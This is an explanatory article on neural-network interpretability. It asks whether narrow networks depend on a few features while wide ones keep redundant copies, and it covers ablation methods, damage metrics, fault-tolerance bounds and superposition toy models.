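# Network width and fragility: do narrow networks depend on a few features while wide ones keep spares?

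## What does it mean for a network's behaviour to be fragile or redundant?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure sets by repeated correction on examples. The trained network may classify photographs, add numbers or continue a text, but nobody wrote down the steps it follows. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps, and one of its oldest methods is to remove part of a trained network and measure what performance is lost. A behaviour is fragile if removing one part, or a very small set of parts, makes it disappear. It is redundant if several parts carry the same information, so that removing any one of them does little harm to the behaviour.

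Many researchers expect fragility to depend on width, which is roughly how many numbers the network computes side by side at each step. This expectation combines two claims that people tend to state together. The concentration claim is that a behaviour in a narrow network depends on a few parts, so removing one of them destroys the behaviour. The redundancy claim is that a wide network stores the same information many times over, so it loses performance gradually as parts are removed. Either claim could be true without the other. A narrow network might have so little room that every part serves many behaviours and no single part is essential to any of them, while wide networks do keep spares. Or narrow networks might concentrate a behaviour in a few parts, and wide ones might concentrate it just as much and use the extra room for other things. Showing that a narrow network breaks easily is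 therefore no evidence that a wide one will keep working when parts are removed.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, describes the usual view in the field that larger models should have more redundant representations and should withstand the removals that make small models interpretable. Lee (2026), in *Width-Induced Functional Redundancy in Large Language Models*, ties redundancy to width rather than overall size. Lee, an independent researcher, argues that widening a model produces overlapping approximations of the same function, so a partly dismantled model drops to a "low-resolution" version of its behaviour. Some of Lee's predictions are clearly testable. For example, if a wider model and a deeper one are matched in parameter count or performance, the wider one should degrade more slowly under random pruning. Grammar and short-range prediction should also outlast multi-step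 reasoning as a model degrades.

Lee's note proposes experiments but reports no results, so it states the redundancy claim without supporting it. Its formal definition is also loose. It counts a network as redundant if the damaged network's output is approximately some transformation of the intact network's output, so a network that gave the same answer to every question would qualify. The predictions about neurons and heads concern random removal, but a model can survive losing many random neurons and still collapse after losing a few critical ones, as some very large language models do.

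### Neurons, features and heads

Each layer of a network takes the list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list, called the layer's activations. It computes each activation by taking a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and applying a simple nonlinear function. A neuron is one position in the new list.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations, which means a weighted combination of neurons. Removing a feature is therefore a different experiment from removing a neuron, even in the same layer. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with one feature along (0.6, 0.8) and another along (0.8, −0.6). If the activations are (7, 1), both features have strength 5, because 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 and 0.8 × 7 − 0.6 × 1 = 5. Setting the first neuron to zero leaves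 (0, 1) and changes the strengths to 0.8 and −0.6. Subtracting the first feature instead leaves (4, −3), where that feature's strength is 0 and the other's is still 5.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a main vector for each word or part of a word and passes it from layer to layer. Each layer adds to this vector the output of a block of ordinary neurons and the output of its attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the standard design, in which a layer with h heads gives each head d/h dimensions, where d is the dimension of the main vector. A final matrix then mixes the heads' outputs.

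Because of that mixing, code meant to remove one head can instead remove part of every head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that made this mistake by zeroing a head-sized slice of the output after the mixing. On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, the damage figures from this code had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

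A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary of directions. These features are an estimate of the model's own, so the result of an experiment that removes one depends on the accuracy of the estimate as well as on the model.

### Width, size and dictionary size

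In a simple classifier, width is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, which sits between the input and output. In a transformer, it can mean the dimension of the main vector, the number of neurons in each block, or the number of heads. These can change separately. For example, the number of heads can double while the dimension of the main vector stays fixed, which halves the dimensions available to each head.

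Parameter count is different from width. Doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the number of weights between them, while adding layers raises the parameter count without changing the width. Published model families usually change width, depth and the number of heads at once. Pythia, a set of open models, goes from 12 layers with 12 heads each at 160 million parameters to 32 layers with 32 heads each at 6.9 billion, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of width. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model has fewer query heads per layer than the 0.5-billion one (12 against 14). Head design may also matter, since Venkatesh finds that models whose heads share part of their computation in groups concentrate tasks in few heads.

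Dictionary size is the number of features in a sparse autoencoder. The researcher chooses it, and increasing it doesn't change the width of the network being studied.

### Ways of removing a part

Researchers ablate, or remove, a part of a network by overwriting its activation with another value while the network runs. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the part's average activation over some set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the part's activation on a different input, and researchers then average the effect over many such inputs.

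*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for switching off part of a network. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11. Training has fitted the later layers to a value near 10, and only the variation within that range carries information about the input. Replacing the activation with 10 removes that information. Replacing it with 0 also shifts every later calculation by an amount that never came up in training, and the network may fail because of that shift. This is a particular problem in transformers because all their components read from and write to the same main vector. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing a head that is irrelevant to the task can disturb later heads that matter.

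Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). The choice of inputs therefore determines what is deleted. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a model completes "The Colosseum is in". Replacing its activations with those from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language or the fact that the sentence is about a place.

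In mean ablation, the average of many activations may not resemble any real one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the argument that zeros and means both take a model too far from activations it could actually have. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, consider resampling probably the most principled choice because every substituted value occurs naturally. In the image classifiers of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), zeroing did significantly less damage than substituting the mean, probably because neurons in many image networks are at exactly zero for a large share of inputs. Two networks may therefore differ in apparent fragility only because the substitute value disrupts one of them less.

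### Measuring the damage

Damage is the intact network's score minus its score after one or more parts are removed, often expressed as a share of the intact score. The simplest measure of fragility is the damage from removing the single most important part. Venkatesh also counts how many heads must be removed, greedily choosing the most damaging first, before 80% of the performance is lost. A low count means the behaviour is concentrated in a few heads. The damage curve plots damage against the number of parts removed and shows whether the behaviour fails sharply or gradually.

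The curve depends on the order of removal and on whether one counts the neurons removed or measures them as a fraction of the layer. Suppose a layer of 50 neurons fails after 5 removals and a layer of 5,000 fails after 50. The wide layer is ten times as robust by count but ten times as fragile by fraction, because it fails after losing 1% of its neurons and the narrow layer fails after losing 10%.

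A damage figure also needs a point of comparison. On a word-copying task, Huang chose the five most damaging heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn at random. The chosen heads clearly mattered, but in a larger rerun the damage was not reliably greater for copying than for arithmetic, so part of it may be general disruption.

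None of this shows how two parts depend on each other. For that one has to remove them separately and then together:

joint-damage ratio = damage(A and B together) / [damage(A) + damage(B)]

When the ratio is 1, the damages add. Below 1, the second removal does less damage than it would have done alone, which is often taken as a sign of redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) interprets its results for a biological model this way, reporting a ratio of 0.74 for pairs of features and 0.59 for triplets from the same pathway. Above 1, each part matters more once the other is gone, as expected if each backs up the other.

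A low ratio of joint damage to the sum of the single damages does not prove that a network has spares, because a chain also produces a low ratio. If A passes a result to B and B passes it to the output, removing either one breaks the chain completely, and removing both does no further damage. The ratio is then one half, although there is no spare copy. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) write the joint damage as the sum of the single damages plus an interaction term, so the ratio equals 1 plus the interaction divided by that sum. In GPT-2 small, they found a negative interaction in all 36 pairs where one head depends on positional information from another.

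The distance between parts can also matter. *Accordion* (2026) studies a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of three adjacent layers together did only 15–33% as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each alone. For three spaced layers, the figure was 96–103%. The low percentages could reflect overlapping work or dependence between neighbouring layers, and the ratio alone cannot distinguish the two.

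Now suppose that A and B are perfect backups, each sufficient for the right answer. Removing either one alone does no damage, but removing both destroys the behaviour. The ratio's denominator is then zero, so we have to look at the joint damage itself. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that single removals from an intact network can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a part that does nothing.

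GPT-2 small has nearly perfect backups for one task. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads largely supply that name. Removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of "Mary" by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined. A damage curve that ranks parts by the damage each causes when removed alone would put perfect backups last, making the network look less fragile than it is.

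### Evidence and a threshold

A small example shows how much depends on the score. Suppose an answer is right if the total evidence for it is at least 6. One network has two parts that contribute 9 and 1, and another has ten parts that contribute 1 each, so both start with a total of 10. We then remove parts from each network, starting with the largest contributions.

| Parts removed | Two-part network: evidence | Answer | Ten-part network: evidence | Answer |
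|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | right | 10 | right |
| 1 | 1 | wrong | 9 | right |
| 2 | 0 | wrong | 8 | right |
| 3 | – | – | 7 | right |
| 4 | – | – | 6 | right |
| 5 | – | – | 5 | wrong |

The two-part network fails sharply by either measure. In the ten-part network, the evidence falls by a tenth of its starting value with each removal, while accuracy on this input stays at 100% for four removals and drops to zero at the fifth. Accuracy alone makes the first four parts look irrelevant and the fifth decisive, though all ten are alike. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against both mistakes. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) contains the general theorem that a thresholded score will jump even if the underlying score moves in arbitrarily small steps.

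The ten-part network can keep working after losing a part even if it has no spare copies. Its parts can all contribute something different, and it keeps working because 10 is well above the 6 it needs. If we measure damage by the evidence lost, the joint-damage ratio of any two parts is exactly 1. But if we measure accuracy, removing any one of five parts does no damage while removing all five does total damage, which is the same pattern that backups produce.

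Averaging over inputs can hide the jump again. Suppose the ten equal contributions are each 0.7 on one input, 0.8 on another, 1 on a third and 2 on a fourth. The answers fail at the second, third, fifth and eighth removal, so accuracy over the four inputs falls from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0. Accuracy declines gradually even though each answer flips in a single step. Strict scoring has the opposite effect and makes a small decline look like a sharp drop. If an answer has to be right in ten independent places, a fall from 95% to 90% accuracy in each place reduces the share of fully correct answers from about 60% to 35%.

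A graded score avoids some of this. For image classifiers, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines both the flip rate, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes, and the margin, which is the raw score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin can shrink a long way before any prediction flips. Huang had the same problem with accuracy at both ends of the scale. GPT-2 small got 0% on simple addition, where accuracy could not fall, and 99.5% on copying, where a large loss of confidence might not change any answers. Log-probability still changed in both cases. Plain probability is a poorer substitute because the same change in a raw score can shift it by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

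Even a graded score of the output can miss a difference between information and behaviour. When the two-part network loses its larger contribution, the remaining 1 still favours the right answer. A researcher who looks inside the network will therefore find the information, even though the network no longer gives the right answer.

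## Why might extra width produce spare copies?

The expectation that large networks survive damage goes back to the connectionists, psychologists and computer scientists who modelled memory and perception with networks of simple units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrast two ways of storing knowledge in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing*. A local representation gives each item its own unit. A distributed representation gives each item a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. To store something new, a distributed memory changes a very large number of weights very slightly. These small changes add up when the stored pattern comes back, but mostly cancel for unrelated patterns. No single connection holds the memory, which suggests that losing one hardly matters.

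Hinton and colleagues discuss different virtues: recalling an item from a partial description, generalising to similar items, and adjusting to a changing environment. Connectionists also used "graceful degradation" to describe a memory model that still retrieves the best match when part of the description is wrong, which is different from still working when a neuron is missing.

A distributed representation doesn't have to be redundant either. Suppose three neurons, each on or off, represent eight items by their eight possible patterns. This code is fully distributed, but losing one neuron affects every item, because it merges the eight into four indistinguishable pairs. A local code, with one neuron per item, would lose only one item. Judd and Munro note in *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes* that a trained network can make full use of a small hidden layer, but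 it then needs completely dependable neurons.

Extra neurons can protect the three-neuron code without copying the original ones. For example, a fourth neuron could be on when the first two differ, a fifth when the first and third differ, and a sixth when the second and third differ. The patterns for any two items would then differ in at least three neurons, so if one neuron gave the wrong value, the nearest valid pattern would still be the right one. The same protection by repetition would take nine neurons, three for each of the original neurons. Judd and Munro found that error-correcting schemes of this general kind emerge when the hidden neurons are noisy during training. A search for near-identical neurons would miss this kind of redundancy.

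### Engineers' doubts

Engineers who wanted to build neural networks in hardware had a practical reason to ask whether the networks would tolerate faults without being designed to. *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* (Piuri, 2001) accepts that a fault in one neuron generally destroys no part of the computation completely, but argues that networks are not intrinsically fault tolerant. Piuri simulated networks with different numbers of neurons and different distributions of neurons among layers, and found that even single errors affected the results appreciably. Retraining a damaged network reduced the error but did not remove it. Piuri applies a strict standard, that the network mask a fault entirely, and his faults include neurons that output wrong values as well as neurons that output nothing. His results therefore rule out automatic, complete protection, but a network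 could fail his test and still degrade gradually.

Deliberately copying neurons makes a network less dependent on any one of them. Replacing each hidden neuron with ten copies and dividing the outgoing weights by ten leaves the output unchanged, and silencing one copy then removes only a tenth of the original neuron's contribution. However, this makes the hidden layer ten times as wide, and Piuri objects that spreading a network over enough neurons can make the hardware infeasible.

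A neuron that gets stuck at a high value can do more harm than one that goes silent. If a neuron's normal activation is 0.1 and its maximum is 1, going silent removes 0.1 times its outgoing weight, while sticking at the maximum adds 0.9 times that weight. To limit such errors, Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, greatly increased the number of hidden neurons and capped each one's contribution. The cap is essential because adding neurons does not reduce the contribution of a strong one that is already there.

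### A bound on how many neurons can fail

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, turned this into a theorem. Take a network with one hidden layer, whose activations lie between 0 and 1 and whose output is a weighted sum of them. It is guaranteed to survive the loss of any N neurons if

N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_max

Here ε is the largest output error we will accept, ε′ is the largest error of the intact network, and w_max is the size of the largest weight from a hidden neuron to the output. The numerator is how much additional error we can accept. Each lost neuron adds at most w_max to the error, because no activation exceeds 1. The added error comes close to this limit when the lost neurons all have the largest weight and are almost fully active.

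The width of the layer does not appear in the formula. Suppose 50 neurons each have an outgoing weight of 0.02, the accepted error is 0.10 and the intact error is 0.04. The network can then lose any three neurons. If we widen the layer to 500 neurons and all the weights shrink to 0.002, the network can lose any 30, which is still 6% of the layer. But if even one weight stays at 0.02, the formula still guarantees only three.

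For a network with L hidden layers, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui bound the output error by

C × Σ_l [ f_l × K^(L−l) × w^(L+1) × Π_l′ (N_l′ − f_l′) × w^(l′) ]

The sum runs over the layers l, and the product over the later hidden layers l′, from l+1 to L. In each layer, N is the number of neurons, f is the number that fail, and w is the largest incoming weight, with w^(L+1) the largest weight into the output. C is the largest value a faulty neuron can send, which is 1 for silenced neurons whose activations lie between 0 and 1. K is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, meaning its steepest slope, which limits how much a neuron can amplify an error in its input. For the standard sigmoid function, K is 1/4. The network is safe if the expression is smaller than ε − ε′.

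In a network with more than one hidden layer, extra width can weaken the guarantee. If a network has two hidden layers with 100 neurons in the second, every largest weight equal to 0.01, and K = 1/4, losing one neuron from the first layer can shift the output by at most 0.25 × 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0025. If the second layer grows to 1,000 neurons and the weights stay the same, the limit rises to 0.025, because the error has ten times as many paths to the output. Extra width strengthens the guarantee only if the weights shrink enough to compensate. Conversely, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui note that a network with small weights needs more neurons to reach the same output.

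### The averaging argument

The worst case may be much harsher than a typical one. To see what happens when neurons are lost at random, suppose that the output is an average of n contributions:

f = (1/n) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Let the contributions have mean c and standard deviation s, so the intact output is c. Removing k neurons at random, without rescaling the rest, subtracts (k/n)c from the output on average. The amount subtracted has a standard deviation of about s√k/n across random choices when k is much smaller than n. Removing one neuron out of 10 therefore removes 10% of the output on average, and removing one out of 1,000 removes 0.1%.

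If we remove a fixed fraction q of the layer, so that k = qn, the average damage is qc at every width. The fluctuation shrinks as n grows, and for large n it is about s√(q(1−q)/n). The table shows both tests for a layer where s = c.

| Neurons in the layer | Average loss, one neuron removed | Average loss, 10% removed | Fluctuation, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
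| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.9% |

So the comparison again depends on whether we count neurons or fractions of the layer. The wide layer does far better on the one-neuron test, but its only advantage on the 10% test is a more predictable loss.

Predictability can even make failure more abrupt. Suppose an answer stays right as long as at least 60% of the output remains. With 10 neurons whose contributions follow a roughly bell-shaped spread, removing 30% at random makes the answer wrong about a quarter of the time, and removing half still leaves it right about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 neurons, the answer is almost always right after losing 30% and almost always wrong after losing half. The wide layer's accuracy on this input therefore drops sharply when about 40% of its neurons are removed.

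In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) study networks in which each neuron fails independently with a small probability p. If all n neurons contribute equally, the average loss is p at every width, and its variance is about p/n. The variance comes only from how many neurons fail, because their contributions don't differ. The paper extends the result to networks with several layers, provided each layer keeps the same internal structure at a finer grain as it widens, with neighbouring neurons computing similar things. A single layer with too few neurons can therefore undo the benefit of width in the other layers.

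In their experiments on handwritten digits, the variance fell as 1/n. But they had trained those networks with penalties that favoured similar neighbours and even contributions, so the experiment confirms the law only for networks trained to meet its assumptions. They also compared three large image classifiers and found that fault tolerance increased with average layer width. This is weak evidence, because the comparison used one image, estimated width from the parameter count, and involved networks of different designs. The theory is also meant for failure rates of about one neuron in a thousand or less, far below the fractions that researchers often remove in ablation experiments.

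### Where averaging fails

This argument depends on s staying bounded as the layer grows. Suppose one neuron supplies half the output at any width, and the others share the rest. Removing a random 10% of the layer still loses 10% of the output on average, but the loss varies widely. About nine removals in ten miss the strong neuron and lose 5%, while the tenth hits it and loses 55%. The fluctuation is about 15% of the output at any width, because s grows with √n and cancels the √n in the denominator. Removing the strongest neuron first eliminates half the output at once. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the extreme case of a network whose output is x₁, so all its other neurons are unused and adding more never helps.

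Neurons may also support different behaviours. If a layer of 1,000 neurons supports 100 behaviours with 10 neurons each, losing one neuron weakens that neuron's behaviour by 10%, the same as in a layer of 10. The relevant n is the number of neurons that contribute to the behaviour being tested, and the averaging argument does not imply that this number grows with the layer.

Redundancy may not grow with width if the extra neurons represent new features. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) trained image classifiers whose second-to-last layer had either 20 or 2,048 neurons. Both reached 99.0% accuracy on handwritten digits. But when the researchers mapped which images produced similar activations, the wide layer also separated 4s with a closed top from other 4s, and 7s with a crossing line from plain ones. The task did not require these distinctions, and the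 narrow layer did not show them.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari then tested whether the additional information was useful. They trained networks to report how far a digit had been shifted sideways, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer to name the digit. Accuracy on the shift task hardly depended on width, while accuracy on the new task rose strongly with it. Part of the rise reflects a bottleneck, since the images have 784 pixels and the narrowest layers had 250 neurons. But accuracy kept rising, more slowly, beyond a width of 784, and exceeded that of a linear classifier using the raw pixels. Depth is a possible confound, because they kept the parameter count roughly constant by making the narrow networks deeper, up to 20 layers. A separate experiment on photographs varied only the width of the second-to-last layer and showed the same pattern.

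The extra neurons in these networks cannot all have been exact copies, because they added new distinctions between styles of digit, and an exact copy gives the next layer no new information. Noisy copies could have helped a little by averaging out the noise, but they would not explain the new distinctions either. The experiments measured what information was present and did not remove any neurons, so they do not rule out a layer that holds both new features and spares.

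### What training does with the extra neurons

Whether the contributions satisfy the averaging argument depends partly on how training starts. In a common scheme, which Gilboa and Gur-Ari used for their last layer, the outgoing weights are random with a typical size of 1/√n. If the activations are of size 1, the n starting contributions are each about 1/√n, with random signs, and mostly cancel, leaving an output of about 1. Training then has to change the output by a similar amount, which it can do by moving each activation by only 1/√n in the helpful direction, because n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. With 10,000 neurons, each activation changes by about 0.01. Theorists call this the lazy regime. Gilboa and Gur-Ari point out that the network may still learn features in this regime, because the output depends on only a few directions in the layer, and the many tiny changes add up along those directions.

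A lazy network spreads its learning over all its neurons, but they are not copies, since each still computes almost the random function it started with. They may not provide much protection either. As the averaging argument predicts, removing 10% of the neurons removes 10% of the learned part of the output. But the neurons also make random contributions left over from initialization, which mostly cancel in the full network. Removing a random 10% of the neurons changes the sum of these contributions by about 0.3, which is √(0.1 × 0.9), on an output of about 1, whether the network has 10,000 neurons or a million. Removing a single neuron does less harm in a wider network, but the damage falls as 1/√n rather than 1/n.

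In the feature-learning regime, individual neurons change substantially. This happens if, for example, each outgoing weight starts at about 1/n. The n neurons together can then change the output by 1 only if each activation changes by about 1, however wide the layer is. No large cancelling contributions are left over, so s can stay bounded and the 1/n law can hold.

Feature learning can also produce actual copies through condensation, in which the incoming weights of many neurons line up on a few directions. For example, suppose that all weights start very small and that the activation function is nearly a straight line around zero, as the S-shaped tanh function is. The output is then close to zero, so the error on each example is roughly the target. Each neuron's incoming weights change in proportion to a_i × v, where a_i is the neuron's outgoing weight and v is the average over examples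 of the input multiplied by the target. Because v is the same for every neuron, the incoming weights turn towards v or −v as training continues, regardless of where they started, and the layer fills with near-duplicates. Later the error changes and the activations leave the straight part of the function, so groups of neurons can move in new directions.

As a layer widens, it may also gain new features first and copies later. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) report in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* that extra neurons add features up to a critical width and duplicate existing ones beyond it. They found this only in networks trained to zero training error with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

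Even true duplicates may contribute unequally to the output. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. Outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore give the same output, and the same training error, as weights of 0.9 and 0.1. But removing one neuron from the even pair eliminates 50% of the pair's contribution, while removing the stronger neuron from the uneven pair eliminates 90%.

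Weight decay does not necessarily make one neuron preferable to several copies. Many modern networks use neurons that output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. One such neuron with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1 contributes 1 and has a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. The total penalty is also 2 for two copies that contribute 0.5 each (1 + 1) or 0.9 and 0.1 (1.8 + 0.2). Weight decay may still help copies to appear by shrinking what remains of the random initial weights that does not improve the fit.

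Noise does favour an even split. If training switches off random neurons at each step, as dropout does, the variance this adds to the output is proportional to the sum of the squared contributions. That sum is 1 when one neuron contributes everything, 0.82 when two neurons contribute 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 when they contribute equally. El-Mhamdi and colleagues added a similar quantity to the training objective, and their networks were about as resilient as networks trained with dropout. Two networks of the same width can therefore differ in fragility because of how they were trained.

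We can study the change from too few neurons to spare ones by training a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" network whose neurons we know. The inputs are four independent numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The teacher has four neurons, each of which outputs the sign of a different input as +1 or −1, and the teacher's output is their sum. A student that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of 4.

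A student network might have two neurons, each of which takes the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs and has an adjustable outgoing weight. The error is 2 if each neuron copies one of the teacher's, and also 2 if each approximates a pair of them by taking the sign of the sum of the pair's inputs. If one neuron copies and the other takes the sign of the sum of the remaining three inputs, the error is about 1.62, the lowest of the three. Removing the copying neuron then raises the error to about 2.62, and removing the shared one raises it to 3. The shared neuron's removal does more damage even though it only approximates three of the teacher's neurons, so a narrow network can be fragile without devoting any neuron to a single feature.

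A student with four neurons can copy the whole teacher and reach zero error, but removing any one neuron raises the error to 1. A student with eight neurons can hold two copies of each teacher neuron. Removing one copy raises the error to 0.25 if the two contribute equally, but removing the stronger copy raises it to 0.81 if the split is 0.9 and 0.1. The student with the uneven split therefore lacks a useful spare, even though it is as wide and accurate as the one with the even split.

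## What happens to features when there are too few dimensions?

In the last example, the student with two neurons did best by sharing one of them among three of the teacher's neurons. A layer can also share its dimensions among features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. This causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the readings of features that overlap with it change too.

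Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small model of this that much of the later theory uses. It compresses a list x of n feature values into a vector h with only m dimensions, then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The width is m, the number of dimensions of h. Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives one reading per feature, which is the dot product of h with that feature's direction. The model then adds an adjustable constant, or bias, to each reading, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of the features' squared errors, each multiplied by that feature's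 importance.

Storing two features in one dimension shows why sparsity matters. Suppose their directions are +1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, reading h along the two directions gives 1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into the correct values, 1 and 0. The model fails only when both features are active, because they cancel. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this with giving the whole dimension to one feature. If each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, dropping one feature gives an average squared error of p, while sharing gives 2p². At p = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

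When the features were rarely zero, Elhage and colleagues' model used its m dimensions to represent the m most important features, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. As they made the features sparser, the model represented more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more complicated arrangements.

### Which features get a direction

A narrow layer may have no direction for some features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained the toy model to represent 32 features in 8 dimensions. Each feature was zero 95% of the time and 0.9 times as important as the one before. The model dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well, which is almost three per dimension. The most important feature it dropped was about a tenth as important as the top one. Removing a dropped feature does no damage because the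 layer never represented it, so ablations of a narrow network only test the features that the network represents after training.

With 20 features and 20 dimensions, every feature eventually got its own dimension, but only after enough training. At 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features still appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, and none did after 8,000. Someone comparing networks of different widths could therefore mistake the effect of too little training for the effect of too few dimensions.

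Guo, Liu and Gore (*Emergent Phases of Superposition*, 2026) varied the width of a much larger toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active at a time on average. In narrow versions, the model represented some features with directions of substantial length and gave the rest almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically alike. The number of represented features grew continuously with width until it included all of them. It was always larger than the number of dimensions, so the model used superposition both before and after it could represent every feature.

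The transition comes from comparing the cost of dropping a feature with the cost of representing it. If E is the average number of active features, and active features have mean strength v and variance σ², the average squared errors per feature are approximately

dropping every feature: (E/n) × (v² + σ²)

representing every feature: (2σ²E² / mn) × log(n/E)

The loss from dropping features doesn't depend on the width m, while the loss from representing them falls as 1/m. Representing every feature therefore gives a lower loss above a critical width proportional to E log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the number active at once. In this experiment that quantity is about 265. Doubling n would raise it only to 300, but doubling E would raise it to 461. If some features are more common than others, the model represents the rarest ones last, which increases the critical width.

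Far below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, so it depends only weakly on width. Far above it, the loss comes from interference and falls in inverse proportion to width. Extra dimensions therefore at first let the network represent more features, and later reduce interference among the features already represented. Neither effect creates the spare copies of features that the redundancy claim requires.

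### The 1/width law in language models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that interference helps explain why larger language models predict text better. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the squared error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap. In their toy model, they could change the amount of superposition without changing the width. A penalty on long directions made the model drop features, and the loss then depended on how common the dropped features were. When they instead pushed every direction towards length one, the model kept the features, and the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, except those that fell very steeply from common features to rare ones. So training can determine whether a layer of a given width drops features or crowds them together.

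Liu and colleagues then examined open language models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^α, where m is the dimension of the main vector. The constant accounts for text that no model could predict. The fitted α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1.

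This fit is weaker evidence about the inside of a language model than it appears. Liu and colleagues treated each token, meaning a word or part of a word, as a feature, and measured overlaps in the output head, the final matrix that turns the main vector into a score for each token. Shi and colleagues caution that these measurements do not identify the mechanism of the loss throughout the network, because they do not cover the intermediate layers. The wider models were also deeper, and Liu and colleagues did not separate the effects of width and depth. They acknowledge that depth contributes to the loss and suggest that its contribution may follow a similar curve.

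The 1/width law also describes intact models. Lower interference makes each reading more accurate and may leave more margin for error, but predicting the effect of a removal requires looking at the geometry of the features.

### Removing one direction from a crowded layer

When five sparse features share two dimensions, the toy model can arrange them as a regular pentagon, with directions of length one at 72° intervals. To delete feature 1, a researcher can project out its direction, w₁:

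h′ = h − (w₁ · h) w₁

This projects the plane onto the line perpendicular to w₁. Each of the other directions loses a fraction of its squared length equal to its squared overlap with w₁, which is cos² 72° = 0.095 for the two nearest features and cos² 144° = 0.65 for the other two. The table shows the result when each remaining feature is active alone with value 1, without biases.

| Active feature | Angle from w₁ | Squared length removed | Its own reading afterwards | Strongest reading afterwards |
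|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72° | 0.095 | 0.90 | feature 2 (0.90) |
| 3 | 144° | 0.65 | 0.35 | feature 2 (0.56) |
| 4 | 144° | 0.65 | 0.35 | feature 5 (0.56) |
| 5 | 72° | 0.095 | 0.90 | feature 5 (0.90) |

Features 3 and 4 become weaker, and activating either one now produces a larger output for a neighbour than for itself. In the intact model, activating feature 3 gives it a reading of 1 and gives feature 2 a reading of 0.31, which a bias of −0.31 would cancel. After the projection, the same bias would leave feature 3 with an output of 0.04 and feature 2 with 0.25. Deleting one feature has therefore also destroyed features 3 and 4, so three of the five are lost.

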